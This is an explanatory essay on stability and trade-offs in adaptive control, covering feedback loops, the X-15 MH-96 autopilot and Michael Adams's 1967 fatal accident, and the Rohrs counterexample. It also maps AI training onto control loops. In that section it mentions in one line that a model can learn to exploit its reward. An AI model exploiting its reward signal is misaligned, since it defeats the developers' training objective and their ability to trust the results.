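# Performance and safety in adaptive control, from autopilots to AI systems

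## Performance, safety and adaptation in a feedback loop

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers that change their own settings while they run. Engineers took it up in the late 1950s for aircraft whose behaviour varied so much during a single flight that no fixed setting worked throughout. A controller that reacts strongly and learns quickly performs well as long as the assumptions behind its design are right. When they are wrong, strong reactions and fast learning leave little room for error, and the controller can drive the machine into violent oscillation. Researchers have since found similar trade-offs in software that learns by trial and error and in the safety training of language models. Some now describe AI systems in control engineering terms.

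### The feedback loop

A feedback loop measures what a system is doing, compares the measurement with what someone wants, acts on the difference and measures again. For example, when a car on cruise control slows down on a hill, the controller detects the error in speed and opens the throttle, and the car speeds up again. Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a car, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. The gain is how strongly the controller reacts to an error, so with a high gain, a small error produces a large correction.

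Feedback is attractive because the designer needs only a rough model of the plant. In one textbook simulation, the same cruise controller takes a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds, whether the car weighs one tonne or three. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, credits feedback with making good systems out of bad components, but lists as drawbacks that it carries measurement noise into the plant and can cause instability.

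A feedback loop is stable if disturbances die away and unstable if they grow. Delay usually causes the instability, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a textbook chapter on feedback systems, explains how. A correction takes time to show up in the measurement. Until it does, a high-gain controller keeps responding to an error it has already corrected, and overshoots. If the overshoot is larger than the original error, the next one will be larger still.

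### The best gain for the model

A small example shows all of this in numbers. Let x be the error and let t count time steps. At each step the controller subtracts k times the error, where k is the gain:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

With k = 1, the error is gone after one step, which engineers call dead-beat control. Smaller gains take longer, larger ones overshoot, and at k = 2 or above the error never shrinks.

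Now suppose that the measurement arrives one step late and the designer does not know it. The controller then subtracts k times the previous error:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Each row below starts from an error that has stood at 1 for two steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, no delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 1, delay | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
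| k = 0.25, delay | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| k = 1.2, delay | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 |

The difference between these rows comes down to the poles of the loop. A pole is a number that tells whether a disturbance dies away or grows, and how fast; here it is the factor that multiplies the disturbance at each step. To find it, try a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ. Without the delay, z = 1 − k, which is zero at k = 1. With the delay, z has to satisfy

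z² − z + k = 0

For k above 0.25, the two solutions are complex numbers of magnitude √k, so the error oscillates. The oscillation shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At k = 1 it continues at a constant size, repeating every six steps. A gain of zero corrects nothing and a negative gain adds to the error, so the loop is stable only for k between 0 and 1. In the long run, the error decays fastest at k = 0.25, where both solutions equal 0.5.

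The perfect gain for the model, k = 1, is therefore exactly where the real loop becomes unstable, and the best gain for the real loop is a quarter of that, k = 0.25. A routine check of the stability margin would not have caught this. The stability margin is how much the plant can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. It is often measured as the factor by which the gain could rise before that happens, and engineers prefer a factor between two and five. On the model, k = 1 would pass with a factor of two, because the loop becomes unstable at k = 2. On the real loop, k = 1 has a factor of one, which means no margin, while k = 0.25 has a factor of four.

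If the delay turns out not to exist, the cautious setting of k = 0.25 still leaves 18 per cent of the error after six steps, whereas k = 1 would have removed all of it in the first. Engineers use the term conservatism for giving up performance to stay safe against conditions that may not occur.

Likewise, in continuous time, a pole with a negative real part means decay and one with a positive real part means growth. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a loop with three identical lags in series is stable only while the gain stays below 8. At 8 it oscillates steadily. At 64, if each lag has a time constant of one second, the oscillation grows about 2.7-fold every second. At a gain of 1, the loop is comfortably stable, but half of any constant disturbance gets through, compared with about a ninth at a gain just under 8.

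Mathematically, an unstable oscillation grows without end, but real machines have limits. A rudder turns only so far, and a throttle opens only so wide. Åström gives the example of a hard disk drive whose motor takes at most half an ampere, which limits its arm's acceleration to about 50 times gravity. When a controller commands more than the hardware can deliver, engineers call this saturation.

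Saturation, a limit on the size of the correction, can make an unstable loop oscillate steadily instead of with ever-larger swings. If the correction in the delayed loop cannot exceed 1 per step and k = 1.2, the oscillation grows at first from a starting error of 0.5. Within about twenty steps it settles into repeating 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, the same sequence that k = 1 produced without a cap. A self-sustaining oscillation like this is called a limit cycle.

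Here the limit cycle only keeps the error swinging. If the plant is unstable on its own, like a stick balanced on a fingertip, saturation can cause a complete loss of control because the controller cannot increase its correction. Delay also matters more for such plants. Shorter sticks fall faster, and Åström estimates that a person, with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds, can robustly balance only sticks longer than about half a metre, whereas a camera-based controller with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance one as short as 4 centimetres.

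### Controllers that learn while they run

An adaptive controller combines an estimator, which works out the plant's current properties from recent commands and measurements, with a rule that recomputes the controller's settings from that estimate. In the simplest designs, the rule treats the estimate as exact.

In a simple plant, a command u reduces the error by b·u, where b is the effectiveness of the control. If b is 1, the dead-beat command, which removes the error in one step, equals the error. But an aircraft's control surfaces lose effectiveness in thin air, and if b drops to 0.5, the same command removes only half of the error at each step. An adaptive controller that commands 1 and measures a fall of only 0.5 estimates b at 0.5 and doubles its gain, so the next correction removes the whole error. This was the appeal of a self-adjusting autopilot for the X-15, a rocket plane that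 flew from dense air to the edge of space.

Three time scales matter in such a system: how long the closed loop takes to correct an error, how long the estimator takes to learn, and how long the plant itself takes to change. The designer sets the second through the adaptation rate, which is how fast the controller changes its parameters.

Learning cannot be instantaneous, because every measurement contains noise. Averaging over 100 independent measurements cuts the random error to a tenth, but it takes 100 times as long as a single measurement, and if the plant changes in the meantime, the average no longer describes it. Learning very fast can also be dangerous. With the one-step delay, the first command does not affect the next reading, so a controller that re-estimates b after every step will put it near zero and raise the gain enormously, when it should cut the gain to a quarter. Designers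 try to make learning much slower than the loop and much faster than the plant's own changes, but a given plant may not leave room for this.

### Two ways to write the trade-off

Suppose x measures how hard a designer pushes a system, performance is 10x − x², and risk rises with x. Performance peaks at 25, when x = 5.

The designer can combine performance and safety in one weighted sum, subtracting w points for each unit of x and maximising 10x − x² − w·x, or can set a hard constraint, such as x ≤ 3, and maximise only performance, 10x − x², within it. With that constraint, the best choice is x = 3, which gives a performance of 21.

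At that point performance is still rising at a rate of 10 − 2x = 4 per unit. Moving the limit from 3 to 3.1 would raise performance by 0.39, close to the 0.4 that the slope predicts. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which measures how much performance the designer would gain, per unit, by relaxing the limit slightly. A limit at x = 6 would have a multiplier of zero, since the optimum at x = 5 is already within it.

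The multiplier also connects the two formulations. With w = 4, the weighted sum becomes 6x − x², which peaks at x = 3, the same value the constraint gave. (This works because the performance curve has a single smooth hump; with other curves, there may be no weight that reproduces the constrained answer.) But the agreement lasts only while nothing changes, because a fixed weight gives up safety whenever the performance gain is large enough. If performance becomes more valuable, rising to 12x − x², the weighted sum with w = 4 peaks at x = 4, beyond the old limit. The constraint keeps x at 3, and the multiplier rises to 6.

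A hard constraint has a different weakness, which is that the model used to set it may be wrong. A limit derived from the delay-free model above would have required k to be below 2. Gains from 1 to 2 would have met that requirement, but the real loop would not have settled.

### An AI system as a loop

Applying this vocabulary to AI requires four terms. A policy is a rule for choosing a system's next action from what it observes. A reward is a score that training is meant to increase. Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request, for instance because the request resembles harmful ones in the model's safety training.

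Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, treat a generative model as a set of nested feedback loops. In the outermost loop of a deployed model, the model is a policy: it acts, the world responds, and the response becomes part of its next input. Slower than all of these is the loop that changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In that loop the reward serves as a sensor, and an imperfect one, since it can go out of date and the model can learn to exploit it. The same model therefore appears in two different positions, as controller in one loop and as plant in another:

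| Part of the loop | A deployed model at work | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The users, software or machines it acts on | The model's own behaviour |
| Controller | The model's policy | The training procedure |
| Measurement | The replies and results that come back | The reward |
| Gain | How strongly the model reacts to them | The size of each weight update |
| Safeguard | Refusals and filters on outputs | A limit or penalty on how far the model changes |

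The counterpart of an adaptive controller is a deployed model that its developer keeps fine-tuning on what happens in use, which combines both columns. The three time scales are the length of a single exchange with the world, the interval between updates, and the pace at which users, attackers and surrounding software change. The list could be longer. *Out of Control* (2025), a paper that argues for formal control theory in AI alignment, finds control at every layer of an AI system, from schedules for the size of weight updates to governance protocols for whole groups of systems.

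These definitions do not establish that the theorems of control theory also apply, which would need separate evidence. The delayed loop has two poles that are easy to compute, but Amo Alonso and Pavone concede that the equations of a language model with billions of parameters rarely allow anyone to predict or certify its behaviour by inspection. They call their framework one useful vocabulary among several.

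Both forms of the trade-off are used in practice. When developers train a model on a reward, they commonly use a weighted sum, subtracting from the reward a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from an earlier reference version of the model. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that this limits how far the model drifts but does not repair a faulty reward. They also describe a hard constraint that acts while the model runs. A simple sensor measures a feature such as negativity from the model's internal activity, and a controller keeps the reading inside a band. The controller acts only when the reading leaves the band, making the smallest change that brings it back to the edge. On the language model Llama-3-8B, this reduced negativity while the text stayed as natural as before. However, the constraint applies to the sensor's reading, which only approximates the negativity of the text.

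The closest analogue of the k = 1 controller is the ordinary training of language models on existing text. After the model predicts each word, the procedure replaces it with the correct one before the model predicts the next. Amo Alonso and Pavone identify this as a dead-beat correction because it removes the error in a single step. This makes training stable and fast, but the model is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. In use, nobody replaces its words, so a small early error can grow over later steps.

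## Adaptive autopilots and the X-15 accident, 1958–1967

The effectiveness of an aircraft's control surfaces depends on dynamic pressure, half the air's density times the square of the speed. On the X-15, dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero at the top of a flight to about 1,900 pounds per square foot. Control effectiveness, b in the earlier example, rose and fell with it within minutes. A gain k high enough for thin air would make the product k·b far too large in dense air, and the loop would oscillate.

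Engineers could handle this with a gain schedule, a table from which the controller selects settings based on measured speed and altitude. But a schedule needs accurate aerodynamic data beforehand and reliable air measurements in flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), US Air Force studies showed in 1956 that a self-adjusting controller could in theory work without the air measurements, and by 1958 trials on two jet fighters had convinced the government that the idea was practical. The X-15 was a much harder test. Honeywell's MH-96 controller, first developed for the X-20 spaceplane, flew on the third X-15 from December 1961. The other two X-15s kept conventional fixed-gain systems.

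### A gain at the edge of instability

With the MH-96, the pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple circuit, the reference model, turned the command into the response the designers wanted. In pitch, the desired response was a lag with a time constant of half a second, so the ideal aircraft would reach 63 per cent of the commanded rate in that time. The controller multiplied the difference between the ideal and measured rates by its gain and used the result to move the control surfaces.

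A high gain makes the aircraft follow the model even when the air changes. In a simple proportional loop, the response settles at L/(1+L) of the command, where L is the gain times the control effectiveness. If L is 1, halving the effectiveness cuts the response from 0.50 to 0.33. If L is 8, the same loss cuts it only from 0.89 to 0.80. The designers therefore wanted the highest gain the loop could have without becoming unstable. Engineers call this the critical gain, and it changed with the air.

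The MH-96 found it by listening for the first signs of instability. As the gain approached the critical value, the loop through the hydraulic actuators began to oscillate at a known frequency, higher than the aircraft's own natural frequency but lower than any at which its structure vibrated. A filter passed only signals near that frequency, and a circuit compared their size with a fixed set point. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the result as

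y = |G·δ| − k_set

where δ is the controller's output, G is the filter and k_set is the set point. When y was negative, the band was quiet and the gain rose. When y was positive, the gain fell. The rule needed no estimate of the aircraft's properties, and unlike the MIT rule, another adaptive scheme of the period, it did not work by reducing a tracking error.

In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe the aim as a gain margin of nearly zero, which is a factor of about one in the terms used earlier.

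The delayed loop from the previous section, which becomes unstable when k·b exceeds 1, shows the risk. If b falls to 0.5, any oscillation dies away, and a rule like the MH-96's will raise k to 2. If b then returns to 1 before the rule can react, k·b is 2 and the oscillation doubles every two steps. An X-15 returning from high altitude went through the same sequence on every flight, with the gain at its maximum as the air quickly thickened.

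In practice the gain drifted above and below the critical value. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's own stick movements contained some signal at the frequency the filter passed, so they lowered the gain even when the loop was not close to instability. This usually did little harm, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain.

The opposite error was more dangerous. A large, slow command could saturate the MH-96's electronics and hide an oscillation from the filter. An amplifier limited to 10 volts does the same thing when it receives a steady 15 volts with a 1-volt ripple: its output stays at 10 and the ripple disappears. With the oscillation hidden, the gain would keep rising in an already unstable loop until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could and the oscillation settled into a limit cycle.

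### What 65 flights showed

Pilots gave the adaptive X-15 about the same ratings as the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight, and better ones where dynamic pressure was low. NASA's 1971 report attributes the similarity to the damping ratio, which is zero for an oscillation that never dies away and one for a response that just avoids overshooting. The adaptive MH-96 system held it at 0.5. On the fixed-gain aircraft it varied but stayed above 0.3 at reasonable dynamic pressures. In a standard second-order system, a ratio of 0.5 gives an overshoot of 16 per cent and a ratio of 0.3 gives 37 per cent, but the pilots regarded both responses as dead-beat.

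During re-entry, however, the MH-96 started with a high gain and damped out most of the aircraft's swings before the air thickened. On the fixed-gain aircraft, the swings usually lasted into the period of rapid deceleration, when their frequency changed too fast for the pilot to damp them by hand.

An X-15 pilot quoted in the same report found the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry, and said it left him time to check instruments and even to sightsee. Thompson and Welsh point out that some of the credit belongs to features that a fixed-gain system could also have had, such as automatic attitude hold. They were also doubtful about the operational aircraft that by then flew with adaptive controls. The conventional X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

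The reduction in preparation was clearer. Engineers could design the system without a gain schedule or accurate aerodynamic data. They once coated one of the two horizontal stabilisers, the tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, with half an inch of heat-shield material, which made it an inch thicker than the other, but handling did not change. On the simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable even when its aerodynamics were so bad that pilots could not control it unaided.

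It was also reliable. In 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected its performance. Technicians found eight other failed components, but none had affected performance in flight. The electronics had two parallel channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other was designed to make up for the loss.

But the programme had also revealed most of the factors in the later accident. Shortly before the MH-96 first flew, an ordinary stability system made an X-15's horizontal stabilisers resonate. The MH-96 used much higher gains, so its engineers added a notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. The filter also delayed signals outside that band, which caused limit cycles. The engineers compromised on a filter with less delay and a lower range of gains.

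The control surfaces' top speed of 26 degrees per second was another weakness. On two flights the pilot briefly lost roll control because pitch commands were using up all the stabilisers' movement. In the incident NASA describes in detail, the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, and a modest pitch command was enough to cause the loss of roll control.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

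Major Michael Adams was to take the adaptive X-15 to about 250,000 feet with several experiments on board. One of them, a moving probe in a wing-tip pod, had a commercial motor. As NASA (2015) recounts, the probe had flown on the X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble, and its designers assumed it would work anywhere the aircraft went. They did not know the motor contained a high-voltage component.

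According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc in the thin air, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft for nearly three minutes. Warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments came on.

The noise also pushed the MH-96's gains down. This would hardly have mattered in denser air, but near the top of the flight the control surfaces had almost no effect and small rockets had to steer the aircraft. Because a high gain normally meant thin air, the MH-96 armed the rockets when its average gain passed the 90 per cent level and disarmed them when it fell below 60 per cent. With the gain held down, the automatic rockets stayed off for most of the ballistic phase, and nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that they were off.

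He had meanwhile switched his main attitude instrument to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally. Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 he rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:26 the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds.

At 10:33:05, shortly after the peak at about 266,000 feet, Adams took direct control of the rockets with a separate stick on his left. He apparently read the attitude instrument as though it were in its normal mode, and turned the aircraft further off its heading. Ground control told him he was a little high but in "real good shape". Fourteen seconds later he reported that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly". As the aircraft descended through 240,000 feet, it was pointing at a right angle to its flight path, and it went into a spin at nearly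 five times the speed of sound.

Adams held the controls against the spin. After three turns, at about 120,000 feet, the aircraft came out of it into a steep inverted dive. His large commands and the fast rotation had hidden the signals that normally bring the gain down, so all the gains had reached their maximum, and dynamic pressure was now rising fast. At 10:34:37 the horizontal stabilisers began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed, which works out at one cycle every 1.5 seconds. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft's motions grew until the loads exceeded its structural limits, and at 10:34:54 it started to break up at roughly 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

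On one flight, the gain changer had therefore set the gain too low at high altitude, which kept the rockets off, and too high in the dive.

### Three explanations

The long-held explanation blames the adaptive gain, and its best evidence is the flight record, which shows the gains at maximum just before the limit cycle. Thompson and Welsh thought adaptation was only partly responsible. They pointed out that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would also have prevented this problem, but wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Orr and VanZwieten took a similar view in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* (2012), noting that the MH-96 ran continuously at the stability limit and that large commands could saturate its analogue electronics and disable the gain adjustment.

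Dydek and his co-authors argued that the MH-96's real deficiency was that nobody had proved it stable. They built a computer model of the aircraft and controller, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand stabiliser, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

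They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combined a conventional controller, with gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part that corrected the conventional one's errors. When a control surface reaches its limit, the aircraft falls short of the reference model, and the controller should not adapt to the error this causes. The new design calculated that part of the error and adapted only to the rest. It also pulled its parameters back if they grew beyond a fixed bound. With the same failure, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as it did without one. The researchers concluded that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) returned to the accident with a similar design in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*.

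That conclusion is too strong. The flight record shows that the noise lowered the gains, switched off the rockets and interrupted the dampers for a few seconds, whereas the simulation tested a lasting loss of effectiveness in one stabiliser. The 2008 model also omits the steering rockets, which the aircraft depended on when the trouble began. It limits how far the surfaces can move but not how fast, and the speed limit was central to the real limit cycle. A simple automatic controller replaces the pilot, so the simulation excludes the possibility of misreading an instrument. The modern design was tested on exactly the kind of failure its equations allowed for, and its conventional part relied on the detailed aerodynamic data that the MH-96 was meant to do without. The simulation does show that a better adaptive controller can cope with a damaged surface when the MH-96 cannot, but it doesn't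 settle what would have happened to Adams.

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) gave a third explanation in a NASA review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. In a companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) combined reconstructed flight data with analysis and simulation of the MH-96, and attributed the accident in large part to electrical faults, instrument failures and cockpit design.

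To understand the limit cycle, the investigators used describing-function analysis, an old technique that Orr thinks engineers neglect. The engineer works out how much a nonlinear component shrinks and delays a sine wave of a given size, and then looks for a size at which the wave would sustain itself around the loop. The X-15's actuators show why size matters. At one cycle every 1.5 seconds, a surface limited to 26 degrees per second can follow a sine wave of only about 6 degrees either side of centre. If the command is larger, the surface falls behind, by up to a quarter of a cycle, and the extra delay makes the loop less stable. A loop like this can be steady after small disturbances and still go into a limit cycle after a violent one. (Rate limits later caused trouble on other aircraft too.)

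The filter's delay and the actuators' speed limit were fixed features of the aircraft, so a limit cycle could occur without adaptation. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, had already reported one, mostly in roll, with the ordinary stability system at high dynamic pressure. In 1967, the adaptive system contributed by keeping the gain at maximum when it should have been falling.

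Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to management's failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment, and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn the pilot. They do not list the adaptation as a cause, but they list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They also conclude that the flight control system induced the limit cycle, which produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to the left-hand stick, as he was supposed to.

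### What survives of the usual lesson

Before the limit cycle began, Adams had flown for three minutes with misleading instruments and intermittent control, then gone through a spin at nearly Mach 5. The popular account, in which an adaptive controller went wrong and destroyed the aircraft, leaves out most of the flight.

One minute after launch, all the telemetry reaching ground control became erratic. A controller noticed unusually large actuator movements during the wing-rocking and reported that the pilot had a control problem. The flight controller acknowledged the warning lights and the loss of the dampers but kept telling Adams that he was on track. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

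It is harder to say how far Adams was at fault. The original accident board suspected vertigo, and according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for it and putting a heading indicator in the control room. The later review found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the boost or the experiments. It emphasized his extremely high workload more, along with an instrument that served two purposes. The instrument did not show which mode it was in, which NASA's 2015 account calls a primary contributing factor. A pilot with a clear display might have corrected the drift in heading, and the gains would then never have reached their maximum in a spin.

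Part of the control lesson is still valid, however. The MH-96 used up its stability margin by design, so it depended on one measurement to determine when to reduce its gain, and large motions could block that measurement just when it was needed. The faults in the cockpit and the control room explain how the X-15 got into the spin, but a controller with more margin would have had a better chance of keeping the aircraft under control in the dive that followed.

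Orr and VanZwieten kept the MH-96's basic idea in a controller for rockets, which NASA adopted for its Space Launch System. A conventional controller does the main work, and the adaptive part multiplies its output by a total gain k_T = k₀ + k_a. The minimum k₀ is fixed, and k_a changes at the rate

a·e²·(1 − k_a/k_max) − α·k_a·y − β·(k_T − 1)

where a, α and β are constants that the designer chooses. The first term raises the gain when the rocket departs from its reference model, by an error e, and fades out as k_a approaches its maximum. The second lowers the gain when y, a measure of unwanted oscillation, grows. The third pulls k_T back towards 1, the conventional controller's own setting, so in an ordinary flight the adaptive part should do almost nothing.

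In 2013 NASA tested the system on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. The MH-96 also had a maximum gain, but a maximum high enough for thin air was far too high for a dive. In the new design, engineers can set the maximum from the stability margin at each point of the flight. In Orr and VanZwieten's example, the conventional controller becomes unstable if its gain doubles, and k_T, which multiplies that gain, can range from 0.5 to 2. At 2 there is no stability margin left, so the rocket would still depend on the controller detecting the oscillation in time.

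## Why adaptive controllers went unstable, and what the repairs cost

The MH-96 raised its gain until its loop began to oscillate. Most other adaptive controllers compare the plant with a reference model and adjust their own settings to reduce the difference. This creates two feedback loops, one correcting the plant and the other correcting the controller. The second loop can become unstable even if every setting it passes through would be safe if held fixed. Early designers rarely checked for this. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) call the 1950s a "brave era" in which ideas went to flight test with very little analysis.

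### The MIT rule

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the MIT rule around 1960. In its simplest use, the designer knows how the plant responds over time but not how strongly. The plant multiplies its input by an unknown factor kp, the reference model uses a known factor km, and the controller multiplies the command by an adjustable setting θ, which should ideally equal km/kp. If y_m is the model's output and e is the plant's output minus y_m, the rule is

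dθ/dt = −g·e·y_m

where g is the adaptation rate. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces e². If the plant's output is too high while the model's is positive, θ falls.

This works only if θ changes slowly enough for the plant to show the effect of each change. Suppose the plant has some inertia, so that its output y obeys

y″ + a·y′ + b·y = kp·θ·R

where R is a constant command. Engineers write these dynamics as 1/(s² + as + b), with s standing for the rate of change. Once the model has settled, the poles of the combined loop satisfy

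s³ + a·s² + b·s + g·kp·R·y_m = 0

and a standard test shows that the loop is unstable if the last term exceeds ab. With b = 1, y_m settles at km·R, so instability begins when g·km·kp·R² exceeds ab.

With a = 2, km·kp = 1 and g = 1, the threshold is 2. A command of R = 1 gives a value of 1, which is below the threshold, so the loop is stable. R = 1.5 gives 2.25, which is above it, and if time is in seconds, an oscillation doubles in size about every 29 seconds. At R = 2, it doubles every 4.4 seconds.

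The command appears squared because it both drives the plant and, through y_m, multiplies the error in the update. Asking for a larger manoeuvre therefore has the same effect as raising the adaptation rate, so an autopilot that behaved well in gentle flight could fail in a sharp turn. The same rule is stable for any constant command on a plant with a single lag, so tests on too simple a model would not have revealed the instability. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) calls the rule's failure unpredictable and one of the reasons practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

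In the 1970s, theorists began to design update laws around a proof of stability. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that can never rise. For a plant with one lag, Hovakimyan and colleagues use

V = e²/2 + b·θ̃²/(2g)

where θ̃ is the error in the controller's estimate and b is now the effectiveness of the control. They choose the update law so that the terms containing θ̃ cancel, which leaves

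dV/dt = −a·e²

where a sets the speed of the reference model. Because V cannot grow, neither error can grow without limit, and a further step shows that e goes to zero. This holds for any adaptation rate and any bounded command.

The proof has two gaps, and each led to a failure. It assumes the real plant has the same structure as the model. It also does not show that the estimates become correct, because V stops changing once e is zero, whatever the value of θ̃.

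### Bursting

Anderson uses a first-order plant to show what wrong estimates can do. The plant obeys

dy/dt = −c·y + b·u

where u is the controller's output and b and c are unknown. The controller replaces them with estimates b̂ and ĉ and chooses u so that, if the estimates were right, the output would follow the command r with a pole at −d:

u = (d·r − (d − ĉ)·y) / b̂

In steady operation nothing changes, so c·y = b·u, and the measurements determine only the ratio b/c. If b and c are both 1, estimating both as 0.1 fits the data just as well as the true values do. Noise can therefore change both estimates without causing any visible error, as long as their ratio stays correct.

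On that line, the closed-loop pole is at −bd/b̂. With b = 1 and d = 5, the pole moves from −5 to −50 as b̂ falls from 1 to 0.1, and the feedback gain rises from 4 to 49. If b̂ then crosses zero and reaches −0.1, the feedback changes sign and the pole is at +50, so any disturbance grows tenfold in less than a twentieth of a second. A real plant with unmodelled dynamics would probably become unstable earlier, while the gain was still rising. Until the loop becomes unstable, the steady output matches the command exactly, so an operator watching the tracking error would have no warning.

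The instability then corrects the estimates. As y swings, its rate of change is no longer zero, so the estimator can separate the effects of b and c. The estimates return to roughly the right values, the plant settles, and the drift begins again. Engineers call this bursting because long quiet periods alternate with short periods of large swings.

Preventing bursting requires persistent excitation, which means that the input stays varied enough for the estimator to determine every unknown parameter. Formally, if w is the vector of signals the estimator uses, the integral of w·wᵀ over every window of some fixed length must be at least α times the identity matrix, for some α above zero. A constant signal is enough to determine one parameter, and a sine wave two.

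Persistent excitation reduces performance because it keeps the system's signals varying, while operators usually want an aircraft or a reactor to be steady. It is also hard to guarantee. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018) point out that an engineer directly controls the command but not the signals inside the loop, and that adaptive systems get weaker guarantees from persistent excitation than linear systems do.

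### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein objected that all the proofs assumed the designer knew the plant's relative degree. This is its number of poles minus its number of zeros, and it determines how far the output lags behind a fast input. The proofs needed it to ensure that the lag in the error loop never exceeded a quarter of a cycle. But real plants have unmodelled dynamics that add further lag at high frequencies, and disturbances that nobody can remove, such as 60-hertz mains hum.

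Their test plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer knows only the form of the first factor, a lag of one second. The second factor is the unmodelled part, which is much faster and heavily damped. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller has two adjustable gains:

u = k_y·y + k_r·r

dk_y/dt = −e·y

dk_r/dt = −e·r

For the modelled part alone, the ideal gains are k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. With fixed gains, the unmodelled part would hardly matter, because the full loop stays stable until k_y reaches about −17, a gain margin of about 17, which is well above the usual range. Hovakimyan and colleagues agree that a conventional designer would not find this plant difficult.

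With adaptation, the simulations went as follows. Frequencies are in radians per second, and 16.1 is about 2.6 cycles per second.

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, but k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |
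| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles with an error, but k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |

When Hovakimyan and colleagues repeated the second simulation, they found a burst: the gains wandered briefly into the unstable range and came back.

Rohrs and his co-authors traced the failures to the update law, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and accumulates the product. Suppose the error is A·sin(ωt + φ) and the measured signal contains C·sin ωt. Their product averages ½·A·C·cos φ, so the controller's gain keeps changing at that average rate for as long as the oscillation lasts. A bounded error therefore produces an unbounded change in the controller, and in this sense the update law has infinite gain.

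At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags by half a cycle, so the growing correction adds to the oscillation it should remove. At other frequencies the correction may not reinforce the oscillation, but k_y can still drift until the loop becomes unstable.

The case of a constant disturbance can be worked out by hand. The command is zero, so the error equals the measured output z, and dk_y/dt = −z², which means k_y can only fall. The loop settles quickly at z = 3/(1 − 2k_y). k_y takes roughly 800 seconds to fall from the simulation's starting value of −0.65 to −17, where the loop becomes unstable. The measured error keeps shrinking until then, from 1.3 to less than 0.09.

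Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues softened their conclusions over three versions of their paper. They wrote in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) that existing adaptive algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods, and reported instability in simulations with disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic found errors in these simulations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues thanked them in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), which used disturbances of between 0.1 and 3 instead.

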